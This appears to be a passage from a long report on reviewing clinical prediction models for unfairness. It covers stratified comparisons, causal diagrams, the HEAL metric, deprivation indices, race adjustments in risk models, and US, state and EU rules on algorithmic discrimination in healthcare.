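Splitting the data also makes each comparison noisier. In the real study, holding age fixed reduced the median gap from 8.9 points to 6.3, while the gap expected by chance rose from 2.0 to 5.4. Some differences stopped being significant because the groups had become small. Still, the remaining gap was barely larger than expected by chance, so age probably explains most of the original gap. When the researchers also held the X-ray view fixed, the number of models with a significant gap rose to 38, which is a reason to keep the question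 open.

A reviewer can calculate the gap within each stratum, such as each combination of hospital, age band and scanner, and then average the gaps. If the average is close to what chance would produce, the factors held fixed may explain the original difference. If it remains large, something else is involved.

Pfohl and colleagues describe a version that avoids splitting the data into many small pieces:

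unexplained gap = the group's actual rate − the whole population's rate, reweighted to the group's mix

In the example, reweighting the whole population to the Medicaid age mix gives 0.28 × 30% + 0.72 × 10% = 15.6%. The actual Medicaid rate is also 15.6%, so the unexplained gap is zero. If the actual rate were 20%, age would leave 4.4 points unexplained.

Reviewers can use a similar method to find out whether a model relies on context instead of the image. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, used notes from patients' earlier hospital stays to estimate how likely each finding was before the X-ray. They then paired X-rays that showed a finding with X-rays that didn't, matching patients whose notes suggested nearly the same risk. The models did substantially worse on these pairs than on the original test set.

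They also kept all the images but gave each one a weight:

weight = share of all patients with this outcome ÷ probability of this outcome given the patient's history

If 10% of patients have a finding, a patient with the finding whose history suggested a 40% chance of it gets a weight of 0.25, and one whose history suggested a 2% chance gets a weight of 5. Surprising cases count for more, so a model can't do well by guessing from the patient's history. Performance fell with this weighting too, though by less. The models may have been inferring patients' histories from the images, but the drop could also have occurred because X-rays of high-risk patients are harder to read.

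### Deciding what to hold fixed

A reviewer could hold any of dozens of factors fixed, and the choice can determine the result. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend first drawing a causal diagram, with arrows from each cause to its effects, to show how the groups come to differ. They analyze several patterns, assuming that the dataset represents the people the model will serve.

| How the groups differ | Example | What to hold fixed |
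|---|---|---|
| They have different inputs, but the same inputs carry the same risk | One group is older, and age raises risk equally in both | The inputs |
| Disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both | Pneumonia is more common in one district and causes the same shadows on an X-ray | The true outcome, by comparing sensitivity and false positive rates |
| The same inputs carry different risks, or disease looks different | Patients with the same blood pressure have more strokes where follow-up care is poor | The predicted risk, by comparing calibration |

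The second row applies only to models that don't use the patient's group as an input. The third row works only if the model estimates risk as well as possible for each group.

Without a diagram, the same number can support opposite conclusions. Unequal false positive rates are normal in the first row, even for a perfect model, but in the second row they shouldn't occur beyond chance. If disease were merely more common in one racial group and looked the same in everyone, a chest X-ray model would have the same sensitivity for both groups. Prevalence alone therefore can't explain the gaps in the 2021 study. Something else has to differ too, such as the mix of diseases behind a label, their severity, patients' ages, how staff took the images or how doctors labeled them.

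Reviewers can partly check which row applies. If adding the patient's group to the inputs improves predictions, the first row probably doesn't apply. Pfohl and colleagues tried this with US census data. When they predicted who had public health insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group, and the other inputs generally did not explain the differences in performance. When they predicted who earned more than $50,000, adding race and ethnicity helped less, and the other inputs explained more of the differences.

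Holding the inputs fixed can also hide a bad model. Suppose a model was trained on few people over 80 and predicts badly for them, and one group has many more of them than the other. At any given age, the model is equally accurate for both groups, so the unexplained gap is zero. The reviewer may conclude that age explains the difference and miss that the developers needed more data on older patients. This is a good reason to report the ordinary comparison next to the adjusted one.

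### When an adjustment hides an injustice

The most serious mistake is to control for something that is part of the injustice. Suppose a model detects 90% of disease cases on a new scanner and 60% on an old one. Hospital A has the new scanner, hospital B has the old one, and segregation influences which hospital patients go to.

| Sick patients | At hospital A | At hospital B | Caught by the model |
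|---|---|---|---|
| 100 White patients | 80 | 20 | 72 + 12 = 84 |
| 100 Black patients | 20 | 80 | 18 + 48 = 66 |

Within each hospital, the model works equally well for Black and White patients. A reviewer who compares patients only within hospitals will therefore report no racial difference, even though the model misses 34 of the Black patients and 16 of the White ones. Segregation affects which hospital patients go to, and the hospital affects whether the model misses their diagnosis, so comparing patients only within hospitals removes this effect from the result.

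Both comparisons are correct, but they measure different things. The comparison within hospitals shows that the model treats patients on the same scanner alike, while the overall comparison shows who will be harmed if both hospitals use it. Drawing a diagram helps because the panel has to state whether a factor is a confounder or a step through which discrimination acts. If the panel can't agree, it should report both results.

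The insurance finding needs the same care. Medicaid doesn't change anyone's age, so comparing patients of the same age is a sensible way to test whether insurance itself matters. But Medicaid patients in these data are younger, and the 2021 study found that models missed disease most often in the young. Models could therefore still miss disease more often in Medicaid patients overall, even if age explains the whole difference.

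### Does the model work best for people in the worst health?

All the tests so far measure whether a model works equally well for different groups. Another Google project, *Health equity assessment of machine learning performance (HEAL)* (Spitz, Chelliah and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a model works better for those who need it most. The researchers rank groups by their health and by the model's performance, then calculate how strongly the two rankings run in opposite directions. This number, R, is positive if groups in worse health tend to get better performance. The HEAL metric is the probability that R is above zero, which they estimate by repeatedly resampling the cases.

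The researchers tested their method on a model that suggests skin conditions from photographs and a short medical history, using 5,420 cases from the United States and Australia. They counted a case as correct if the model's top three suggestions included the diagnosis made by a panel of dermatologists. They measured each group's health by years of life lost to early death, and when comparing groups by age or sex, they also counted years lived with disability.

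| Groups compared | Conditions | HEAL metric |
|---|---|---|
| Race and ethnicity | All | 80.5% |
| Sex | All | 92.1% |
| Age | All | 0.0% |
| Age | Skin cancer only | 73.8% |

The result for age needed attention because people over 70 had the worst outcomes from skin conditions other than cancer, but the model did not perform best for them.

*HEAL* (Schaekermann and Horn, 2024) describes the model as "80.5% likely to perform equitably" across racial groups. Such percentages are easy to misread because the metric measures only the direction of the ranking. With two sexes, R can only be 1 or −1 unless there is a tie, so the 92.1% means that the model performed better for the sex with worse health in about 92% of the resamples, perhaps by a tiny margin.

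Schaekermann and Horn also give an example of how a developer could improve the HEAL metric by harming patients. One model is right for 75% of a group in poor health and 80% of a group in good health. A second model is right for 75% and 70% of the same groups. The second model has the better HEAL metric, although its only difference is that it is less accurate for the healthier group. Schaekermann and Horn therefore recommend accepting a change only if performance doesn't get worse for any group.

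Matos and colleagues question a version of HEAL based on sensitivity, because the choice of outside health data may be arbitrary and the trade-offs are ethically complex. Schaekermann and Horn acknowledge that the metric can't show whether using a model would reduce differences in health. HEAL seems most useful for prompting a panel to look up which groups have the worst outcomes, a step that ordinary performance comparisons leave out.

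### Small groups and combined categories

Someone can be poor, Black and on Medicaid at once, and a comparison by race alone may miss problems that affect people with this combination. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a newer type of model still had larger gaps between groups defined by a combination of traits than between groups defined by one. The model's underdiagnosis rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

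*Looking Beyond What You See* (Moukheiber, Mahindre et al., 2023) divided the Boston X-rays into eight groups by race, insurance and income. For each finding, it calculated the gap between the best and worst group in sensitivity and in false positive rate, and took the larger gap. With ordinary training, that gap averaged 42 points across the findings. Retraining the model's last layer on equal numbers of X-rays from each group, with a penalty for unequal errors, reduced the average to 32 points. The average AUC fell slightly, from 0.786 to 0.776.

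Much of that 42-point gap could be due to chance. The test set had only 2,500 images. If its mix resembled the full data, the smallest group (non-White patients with high income and the higher insurance category) had about 84 of them. A finding present in 5% of images would appear in about four of those 84. With four images, measured sensitivity can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The income data also describe the areas where patients live rather than the patients themselves, so a poor patient in a rich neighborhood may be in the wrong group.

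Dividing patients into more groups tends to widen the gap between the highest and lowest measured sensitivity, even when the model is equally sensitive for every group. Suppose the true sensitivity is 80% and each group has 25 patients with the condition. The standard error of each group's measured sensitivity is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 25), or 8 percentage points. The highest and lowest results will differ by about 9 points on average with two groups, and by about 23 with eight. A reviewer who compares many small groups and reports only the largest gap is therefore likely to find an apparent injustice even if the model has none.

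Panels can limit chance findings by choosing a few combinations of patient characteristics in advance, each with a reason from the checklist. For example, a panel might compare Medicaid patients who live far from a clinic with those who live near one. Reviewers should count patients rather than images, calculate the gap expected by chance for groups of that size, and correct for the number of comparisons.

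*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a consensus document, recommends that developers report performance for every relevant group with a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval, and explain when a group has no data. A wide interval is more informative than an empty row because it shows that nobody yet knows how well the model works for those patients. When a group has only four sick patients, the panel can also read all four records.

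## Deciding what to change, and what the law requires

Once a test has confirmed a problem, the panel has to recommend a remedy, and the right one depends mostly on where the problem arose. For example, changing the threshold won't correct a label that records spending instead of illness, and relabeling won't add data on patients who never reached the clinic.

| Remedy | When it fits | Main drawback |
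|---|---|---|
| Change the label | The label records payment, testing or somebody's judgment instead of illness | The better measure may be missing for the same patients |
| Collect better data | Some patients' records lack diagnoses, tests or visits | It is slow, and may help well-recorded patients more |
| Adjust thresholds | The model ranks patients well in every group, but one cutoff misses more disease in some | It can't help patients whom the model ranks wrongly |
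| Add social variables | Patients with the same clinical data have different real risks because of their circumstances | The model may learn to repeat existing neglect |
| Limit the use | The model works only for some patients, places or purposes | Everyone else loses any benefit |
| Withdraw the model | It does more harm than good and nobody can repair it soon | Staff return to their old methods, which may be worse |

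Changing the label has the best evidence behind it. The manufacturer of the cost algorithm removed most of its racial disparity this way. Better data can also help if they come from a new source, as patients' own reports did for the All of Us diabetes model.

Adjusting a threshold takes little work because developers don't have to retrain the model, but they need reliable labels to set the new one. Suppose 200 people in a group have a disease, but doctors recorded it in only 150 of them. The developers choose a threshold that catches 80% of the recorded cases, or 120. If it catches only 20 of the 50 unrecorded cases, which may look milder, the true sensitivity is 70% (140 of 200), but the developers will still measure 80%.

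A hospital can limit a model's use the same day, so this is a good first step while developers repair the model. For example, the model that predicts blood sugar from eye photographs shouldn't be used in clinics that keep their sickest patients unless somebody has tested it there. The hospital also needs a plan for the patients it excludes. If it switches off a diabetes model for patients with thin records, a nurse could call them instead.

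Before withdrawing a model, the panel should find out what would replace it. Doctors corrected only a little of the cost algorithm's bias, so their choices without it might not have been much fairer. At a minimum, a model's net benefit should not be below zero for any group, because flagging nobody in that group would then be better than using the model.

### Adding social variables to hospital models

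If poverty raises a patient's risk, a natural fix is to give the model data on poverty. Yang, Kwak and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction*, using the records of 42,665 adults in intensive care at the Boston hospital. They used zip codes to link the records to three public databases on local conditions, such as income, schooling, housing and transport. They then trained models with and without the community data to predict death in the hospital, death within a year and readmission within 30 days.

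Adding community data did not make the models more accurate. Community data alone predicted each outcome with an AUC below 0.60. For readmission, a model that used laboratory results, diagnoses and other structured data had an AUC of 0.67 with or without the community data. Among 13,324 All of Us participants from across the United States, the AUC likewise stayed at 0.60 when the community data were added.

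Adding an index of social vulnerability to a readmission model that also used clinical notes did lower its false positive rate, from 35% to 27%, but it also lowered its sensitivity. Both usually fall when a model flags fewer patients without ranking them any better. Raising the threshold for flagging patients would also lower both, without any social data.

Calibration error, the average difference between predicted risks and actual rates, fell from 0.39 to 0.35 in the same model. Only about 6% of these patients were readmitted, so an average error of 35 percentage points is still very large. Standard recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks to match observed rates, would probably reduce it far more.

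Yang and colleagues conclude that community data can make models fairer for particular groups. They looked for statistically significant changes in calibration error, false positive rate and sensitivity among patients with diabetes. Adding up their results gives these totals, out of 81 comparisons for each group:

| Patients with diabetes | Significant improvements | Significant deteriorations |
|---|---|---|
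| All | 1 | 3 |
| Black | 7 | 7 |
| Over 75 | 5 | 1 |
| Female | 3 | 1 |
| Non-English-speaking | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 19 | 14 |

The researchers found 33 significant changes in 405 comparisons, compared with the roughly 20 that chance alone would produce at a 5% significance level. The results for patients over 75 look the most promising. For Black patients, adding the community data did harm as often as good, so a panel can't assume it will help the group it is worried about.

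A study of heart failure at Northwestern University was more encouraging. According to HealthITAnalytics' *Using Social Determinants of Health Data in Machine Learning Reduced Bias*, the researchers added 15 social measures, including two indices of neighborhood deprivation, to five models that predict outcomes for hospitalized patients. The best model had underdiagnosed women, Black patients and poorer patients, and its predictions became fairer with the measures included. The senior author, Yuan Luo, said the original model had missed uninsured and Medicaid patients at higher risk of dying or of a long stay. The article does not give the size of the improvement.

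The two studies don't necessarily conflict. People manage heart failure at home for years, and food, money and transport affect how well they do. In intensive care, Yang and colleagues suggest, a patient's present condition may matter more than what led to it. The Boston patients also came from one state, and the researchers used county averages to protect the patients' privacy. One of the three databases had only 56 distinct sets of values for all of these patients.

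Data on each patient's own circumstances would probably predict better, and Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which such data did. But these data are scarce. Fewer than 15% of All of Us participants had completed its survey on social conditions, and those who had completed it had done so only once.

Community data can be useful even when the model doesn't use them. When the researchers compared false positive rates by neighborhood, they found higher rates among patients from areas with low incomes, less schooling and more commuting by public transport. This suggests where to look for unfairness, though it doesn't prove that the model is unfair. Such comparisons sometimes also suggest a remedy outside the model. For example, some insurers and health systems already pay ride-share companies to take patients to appointments, and Yang and colleagues cite evidence that these programs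 have reduced costs and urgent care visits.

### Deprivation indices and the people they misjudge

A deprivation index combines several facts about an area into one number. *Incorporating area-level social drivers of health in predictive algorithms* (Foryciarz, Gladish and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should consider these indices because they are public, well documented and available for nearly every address. The American Heart Association already uses one in a cardiovascular risk score.

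Their example is the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, which predicts whether chronic kidney disease will progress to kidney failure. Its inputs are age, sex, estimated kidney function and the amount of protein in the urine. They first draw a causal diagram in which neighborhood income and segregation affect access to care, healthy food and safe places to exercise. They then choose two indices to cover the parts of the diagram the equation leaves out.

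The Social Deprivation Index runs from 0 to 100 and covers poverty, employment, education, housing, household composition and transport. The Index of Concentration at the Extremes (ICE) measures racial and economic segregation together:

ICE = (A − P) ÷ T

A is the number of White residents with incomes in the top fifth nationally, P is the number of non-White residents with incomes in the bottom fifth, and T is the total population. An area of 4,000 people with 1,200 in the first group and 400 in the second scores 0.2. An area with 1,000 people in each group scores 0, as does an area with nobody in either, although life in the two may be very different.

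Foryciarz and colleagues show how to choose the indices but do not test whether adding them improves the equation's predictions. They also warn that an index describes a place and may be a poor substitute for information about a person.

The size of this error depends on how patients are distributed across neighborhoods. Suppose poor patients have a 20% risk of kidney failure and everyone else has a 10% risk. In one neighborhood, 40% of patients are poor, so the average risk is 14%. In another of the same size, only 5% are poor, so the average is 10.5%. A model that uses only a patient's neighborhood predicts the local average for everyone who lives there.

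| Patient | True risk | Prediction without an index | Prediction with an index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, in the poor neighborhood | 20% | 12.25% | 14% |
| Not poor, in the poor neighborhood | 10% | 12.25% | 14% |
| Poor, in the rich neighborhood | 20% | 12.25% | 10.5% |
| Not poor, in the rich neighborhood | 10% | 12.25% | 10.5% |

The index slightly improves predictions for poor patients in the poor neighborhood but worsens them for poor patients in the rich one. An audit by neighborhood would miss this error because the average prediction for each neighborhood is exactly right. A reviewer needs some information about individuals, such as whether they have Medicaid, to find it.

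Smaller areas usually reduce this problem. Foryciarz and colleagues use census tracts, which have more consistent populations than counties. They point out that the postal service designed zip codes for delivering mail, not for grouping similar households. A patient's current address may also be a poor guide to where they lived 20 years ago, which matters for kidney disease because it can take decades to develop.

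An index can also show whether a model is likely to work somewhere new. The primary care patients in the kidney example tended to live in wealthier and Whiter areas than the US population. A developer who used their records would need to test the model in poorer areas before selling it there, whether or not the model used the index as an input.

### When a social variable costs someone care

A more accurate model can direct care away from poor patients. Suppose two patients are equally ill. The one from a rich area will cost $12,000 next year, and the one from a poor area will cost $7,000 because she has trouble getting appointments. A model without social data predicts the average, $9,500, for both, so a care program that accepts anyone with predicted costs above $9,000 takes them both. After developers add a deprivation index, the model predicts both costs exactly, and the program rejects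 the patient from the poor area.

Here the social variable has made a bad label more harmful. Foryciarz and colleagues advise developers to ask whether including social data would "reinforce an unjust equilibrium," as it does in this example. A panel should therefore fix the label before considering adding social variables.

Insurers and hospitals could also use an accurate prediction to ration care. If patients from poor areas have left nursing facilities early because they couldn't afford to stay, a tool trained on those stays with neighborhood as an input would predict short stays for later patients from the same areas. An insurer could use that prediction to justify paying for fewer days. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Assessing the impact of social determinants of health on predictive models* that early readmissions count in programs that pay hospitals for performance. A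 hospital could use a high predicted risk of readmission to arrange a home visit, or to avoid admitting the patient.

None of the studies above documents an insurer or hospital doing this. The risk comes from financial incentives, and it would be hard to detect because neighborhood and income look like neutral inputs. PYMNTS's *AI, Medicine, and Social Determinants of Health Data* (2026) calls the problem proxy discrimination, in which such variables stand in for legally protected characteristics.

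One sensible safeguard is to use social variables only to add services, never to remove them. A hospital could use a deprivation score to offer transport or a longer appointment, and keep it out of any model used to decide who gets a bed, a referral or coverage. Reviewers can check this by changing only the social variable and seeing whether anyone loses care.

### Race as an input

Some clinical algorithms use race as an input, which critics argue can harm the patients it is supposed to describe more accurately. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) warn that race adjustments may direct more attention or resources to White patients, as the old kidney equation did. Race may also stand in for circumstances that developers could measure. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis of 47 prostate cancer studies. It found that Black patients had higher death rates from the disease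 in studies that took little account of social conditions, and lower death rates in studies that took more account of them.

Other researchers worry about removing race from models. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* describes a concern that doing so could make predictions less accurate for everyone and especially disadvantage minority patients whose prognosis differs. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* quotes a federal agency that favors adding or substituting more specific variables, such as genetic information and neighborhood conditions. It also quotes a warning that removing race from kidney estimates made them consistently too low for African American patients.

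Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) argue in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* that if clinics record a risk factor less reliably for Black patients, a model that ignores race will rely too much on that factor for those patients. They tested this on colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black.

Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history of the cancer (5.9% vs. 8.4%) and more likely not to know their family history (7.2% vs. 4.4%), although they were slightly more likely to develop the cancer within ten years. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% for White participants but made no difference for Black participants.

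The researchers compared a model that ignored race with one that included it and let the effect of family history differ by race.

| | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio for family history, White participants | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Odds ratio for family history, Black participants | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| AUC, Black participants | 0.608 | 0.611 |
| AUC, White participants | 0.612 | 0.613 |
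| Black share of the half with the highest predicted risk | 66.1% | 74.4% |

Without race, the model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. Including race largely corrected this, though it hardly changed the AUC. If a clinic used the scores from the model with race to decide whom to screen, more Black patients would qualify.

The result is good evidence against removing race automatically, but weaker evidence that missing family histories are the reason. The model with race gives Black participants without a reported family history 38% higher odds of cancer than similar White participants. If 8.4% of Black participants really had a family history, the same share as White participants reported, the missing 2.5 percentage points would make up about one in 38 of those with no reported history. If each of them had 1.8 times the usual odds, the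 average odds in that group would rise by only about 2%.

Missing histories also can't explain why a reported history did not predict higher risk for Black participants, because those who reported one should still have had a higher risk. Some reports may have been wrong, or relatives' cancers may have led people to get screened. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson acknowledge that other kinds of misreporting may contribute and that the higher odds probably have several causes, including screening, access to care and the environment. Their findings held when they added education, income and insurance, so these measures could not simply replace race in this dataset.

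They also warn that race adjustment can fail if the label is biased. A cost model that included race could learn that Black patients cost less than equally sick White patients, and it would then give them even lower scores. The same input can therefore increase a group's care in one model and reduce it in another.

A panel can settle most cases by testing the model with and without race. It should check the label first, then compare the two versions' calibration in each group and count the patients who would gain or lose care. If race improves the predictions, the panel should look for more specific variables that could replace it. If there are none and the patients with poorer data would benefit, keeping race for now seems reasonable. The hospital should record the reason and set a date to review the decision.

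### The federal rule on decision tools

The main US rule is section 92.210 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which implements the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination in healthcare. It applies to organizations that receive money from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), including most hospitals and many insurers. It covers any tool they use "to support clinical decision-making," from a paper flowchart to an AI model. According to eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), in the text current to July 16, 2026, these organizations have three duties:

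- They must not discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through the use of such tools.
- They must make reasonable, ongoing efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of those characteristics.
- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The ban has applied since July 5, 2024. Organizations had another 300 days, until May 1, 2025, to comply with the other two duties.

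The rule does not forbid race as an input. It also doesn't specify a fairness measure or a largest acceptable gap, or require a panel review, so a hospital has to decide what counts as reasonable. Records of what the panel asked, tested and changed would probably help the hospital show that it made an effort.

The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, which leaves out some of the models most in need of review. A chest X-ray model that receives only an image has no input variable for race, even if it can infer race from that image. Income, insurance and zip code don't trigger the duty either, so an ordinary deprivation index probably doesn't. ICE might, because its formula uses counts of White and non-White residents. A hospital would have to identify the cost algorithm because it used age and sex, even though it didn't use race. All of these tools fall under the general ban, whether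 or not a hospital has to identify them.

Hospitals should also get legal advice about thresholds. Setting a separate threshold for each race uses a protected characteristic, unlike setting one for each X-ray view. A hospital that wants race-specific thresholds should be able to explain why a less direct remedy would not work.

It is also less clear now how the government will treat unintended harm. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a policy that looks neutral can count as discrimination if it harms one group more than others without good reason, even if nobody meant it to. In 2026, HHS issued a final rule ending its use of this doctrine under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, color and national origin (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

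Most of the problems a determinants review finds are of this kind, since few developers set out to disadvantage anyone. Section 92.210 is a separate rule, but according to the eCFR, it relies on Title VI's enforcement procedures for race discrimination. The change may therefore make it harder to challenge a biased model that doesn't use race, without making the model any safer for patients. How far the change affects section 92.210 is uncertain.

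### What developers have to disclose

A hospital can't identify a tool's inputs if the vendor won't reveal them. Since January 2025, a federal certification program has required electronic record software that offers a predictive tool to give users 31 facts about the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, whom it is meant for, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

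The government is now ending these requirements. On October 26, 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the program, finalized the HTI-5 rule. It removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The cuts include the AI disclosures, often called model cards, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). ONC had proposed a larger overhaul in December 2025 but scaled it back (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*).

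ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the official text of the rule, argues that fewer requirements will give developers more time to work on what hospitals need and make it easier for new companies to compete. The rule appeared in the Federal Register on October 28 and takes effect on December 27, except for a few amendments that take effect on January 1, 2027. The old requirements were therefore still formally in force in early December.

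Hospitals will keep their duty to look for protected characteristics among a tool's inputs, but will lose a federal guarantee that vendors tell them what the inputs are. They can replace it by putting disclosure into their contracts. The old federal list is a good starting point, and a determinants review needs some further details:

| Subject of the disclosure | Details to request |
|---|---|
| Developer and funding | Whether anyone involved earns more when patients receive less care |
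| Intended use and population | The clinics, regions and insurance types in the test data |
| Label | The event that creates it, and how developers labeled patients nobody tested |
| Inputs | Any use of race, language, address, insurance or notes by staff |
| Training data | The years covered, and how many patients in each group every filter removed |
| Performance | Sensitivity, false positive rate and calibration for each group, with margins of error |
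| Maintenance | Who checks the model after a change in payment rules, guidelines or equipment |

Large hospital systems can probably insist on these terms, but a small independent hospital has less bargaining power and may have to join with other hospitals or choose a different product.

The federal government has also reduced the collection of social data. In 2024 Medicare's hospital quality program began requiring hospitals to report whether they screened inpatients for needs such as food, housing and transport. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services removed those measures in 2025. Hospitals can still screen patients, but some may stop. A dataset that spans the change could then show fewer recorded needs even if patients' circumstances had not improved.

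### State and European law

The federal nondiscrimination rule leaves room for stronger state laws. California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, applies to insurers that use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary. The tool must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances and can't rely only on data about a group. An insurer that ended a patient's stay only because similar patients had gone home by then would have trouble meeting this standard. Under the law, only a doctor or another qualified professional can deny care as medically unnecessary.

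A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 is narrower. It bans developing or using AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and states that a disparate impact alone isn't enough to prove intent. A review that found a large but unintended gap between groups would not be enough to show a violation of the ban. The law also requires healthcare providers to tell patients when AI is used in their care, with some leeway in emergencies.

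Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets data requirements for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, emergency triage tools, and tools that set prices or assess risk for health insurance. Developers must examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also consider the geographical, behavioral and other circumstances in which people will use the system. These circumstances are close to what the checklist's upper three levels cover.

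Testing for bias often requires sensitive information such as ethnicity, which European privacy law protects. The Act lets developers of high-risk systems process this information to test for bias under strict conditions, one of which is that other data would not be enough.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to uses such as triage and insurance from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to as late as December 2, 2027, and the second to as late as August 2, 2028. Developers can confirm the date for their product in the current consolidated text. Waiting for the deadline would be a mistake even if it is postponed, because collecting representative data can take years.

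## How well such reviews find real problems

Bennett and colleagues published the checklist with one case study, their own review of Google's eye and X-ray models. They had no second panel working without the list and no set of problems known in advance, so the study can't show how many problems the panel missed or how many of its suspicions came from the list. Researchers checked a few of the panel's explanations against data and found that the one about referrals held up but the one about collarbones did not.

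Other groups have built similar tools and tried them on real models or studies, which gives a rough idea of what a structured review can do.

### Readmission models, on paper and in data

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) presents about a dozen questions on six sources of bias, from the choice of label to the way staff respond to a score. The team tried the questions on four models that predict whether a patient will return to the hospital within 30 days. One researcher assessed each model from the published literature, at least two others checked the answers, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. This is a sensible way to reach an answer, but it doesn't measure how often reviewers working separately would agree.

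Two simple scores, LACE and HOSPITAL, raised the most concerns. LACE uses only four inputs and HOSPITAL only seven. Like the other two models, they predict hospital use, which depends on access to care as well as illness. The team feared that such models would underestimate risk for people who face barriers to care. It found no studies comparing the models' performance by race or income.

The same lead author made that comparison two years later. In *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024) ran LACE and a version of HOSPITAL without its two blood tests on 10.6 million discharges.

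| Score and state | Readmissions missed, White patients | Readmissions missed, Black patients | False positive rate, White patients | False positive rate, Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE, Maryland | 72% | 63% | 11% | 16% |
| LACE, Florida | 71% | 60% | 12% | 18% |
| HOSPITAL, Maryland | 75% | 69% | 10% | 12% |
| HOSPITAL, Florida | 71% | 59% | 12% | 14% |

Both scores missed a larger share of White patients' readmissions, which the researchers call "contrary to our assumption." HOSPITAL had some of the smallest racial gaps in the study, although it was one of the two models that looked most worrying in the checklist review.

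The test relied on the label that the checklist had criticized, so this result doesn't prove the checklist wrong. If a Black patient needed to return to the hospital but stayed away, a correct warning appears in the data as a false alarm. Black patients in Maryland had longer stays and more chronic conditions than White patients, which fits this explanation. Their readmission rate was also higher (12.8% vs. 11.1%), and a single cutoff tends to miss fewer cases in a group with higher risk. A better test would compare the laboratory values of Black and White patients with equal scores, as researchers did for the cost algorithm.

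The racial gaps also varied widely between hospitals and were smaller where a higher share of patients were Black. Nobody could have learned this from a model's documentation. Such a checklist seems better at identifying what to measure than at predicting the result. The 2024 study covered only two of the four models, so it can't show whether the checklist ranked all four correctly.

### Two reviewers and 35 Dutch studies

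Altamirano, Vreeken and Ghebreab (2025), in *Machine Learning and Public Health*, measured agreement between two reviewers who separately scored 35 public health studies with Dutch data or authors. Their tool, RABAT, has ten questions about how well a paper discusses bias, each scored from 0 to 3. Eight of the ten questions had average scores low enough to count as "high risk." A low score means the papers say little about bias, and their models may or may not be biased. The researchers adjusted the cutoffs to fit the observed scores, so "high risk" is partly relative.

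The two reviewers gave the same score 71% to 89% of the time, depending on the question. Agreement was highest, at 89%, on whether a study discussed bias in terms of fairness, but 31 of the 35 studies scored zero on that question. The average score was 0.06, or about half a point for each of the other four studies. Evidently one reviewer gave each of those four a 1 and the other gave a 0, so they never agreed that a study had discussed fairness. The figures for the question on sensitive attributes, such as ethnicity, imply the same pattern.

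High agreement between two reviewers can mean only that both noticed when something was absent. To learn how reliable its judgments are, a panel should report how often its members independently raised the same concern.

RABAT draws on PROBAST, an established tool for finding flaws in studies of prediction models. A newer version, PROBAST+AI, also covers AI models, but according to Altamirano and colleagues, it offers only high-level advice on comparing subgroups and doesn't explain how to evaluate fairness. It can help a panel decide whether to trust a reported AUC, but the panel would still need other questions to find out which patients the model performs poorly for.

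### Two frameworks tried inside hospitals

BE-FAIR, a framework from UC Davis Health in California, has nine steps that run from choosing the team to monitoring the model's results. Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, 2025) applied it to a model that predicts emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays, using data on 114,311 patients.

The developers trained the model on equal numbers of patients with and without a hospital visit, so it overestimated risk for everyone. It overestimated risk less for Black and Hispanic patients, so they were more likely to end up in the hospital than White patients with the same predicted risk. Among people with the same prediction, those from the least healthy neighborhoods also had more visits than those from the healthiest.

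Sensitivity, however, was highest for Black patients. At the cutoff for outreach, the model identified 51% of Black patients who later had an unplanned hospital stay, compared with 39% of White patients, 35% of Hispanic patients and 30% of Asian American and Pacific Islander patients. The team kept the cutoff, partly because staff time was limited. It trained staff to collect data more consistently and to call patients at different times of the month, after some patients said that competing priorities made it hard to answer the phone.

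A competent statistician could have found the calibration differences without a nine-step framework. Talking to patients revealed the problem with phone calls, which no comparison of error rates would have shown. This is modest evidence that the broader process helps, although the study had no comparison team working without the framework. The analysis also excluded 31,470 patients with missing data, more than a fifth of the total. The team reports no substantive differences between them and the rest, but these patients should be the main concern in an equity review.

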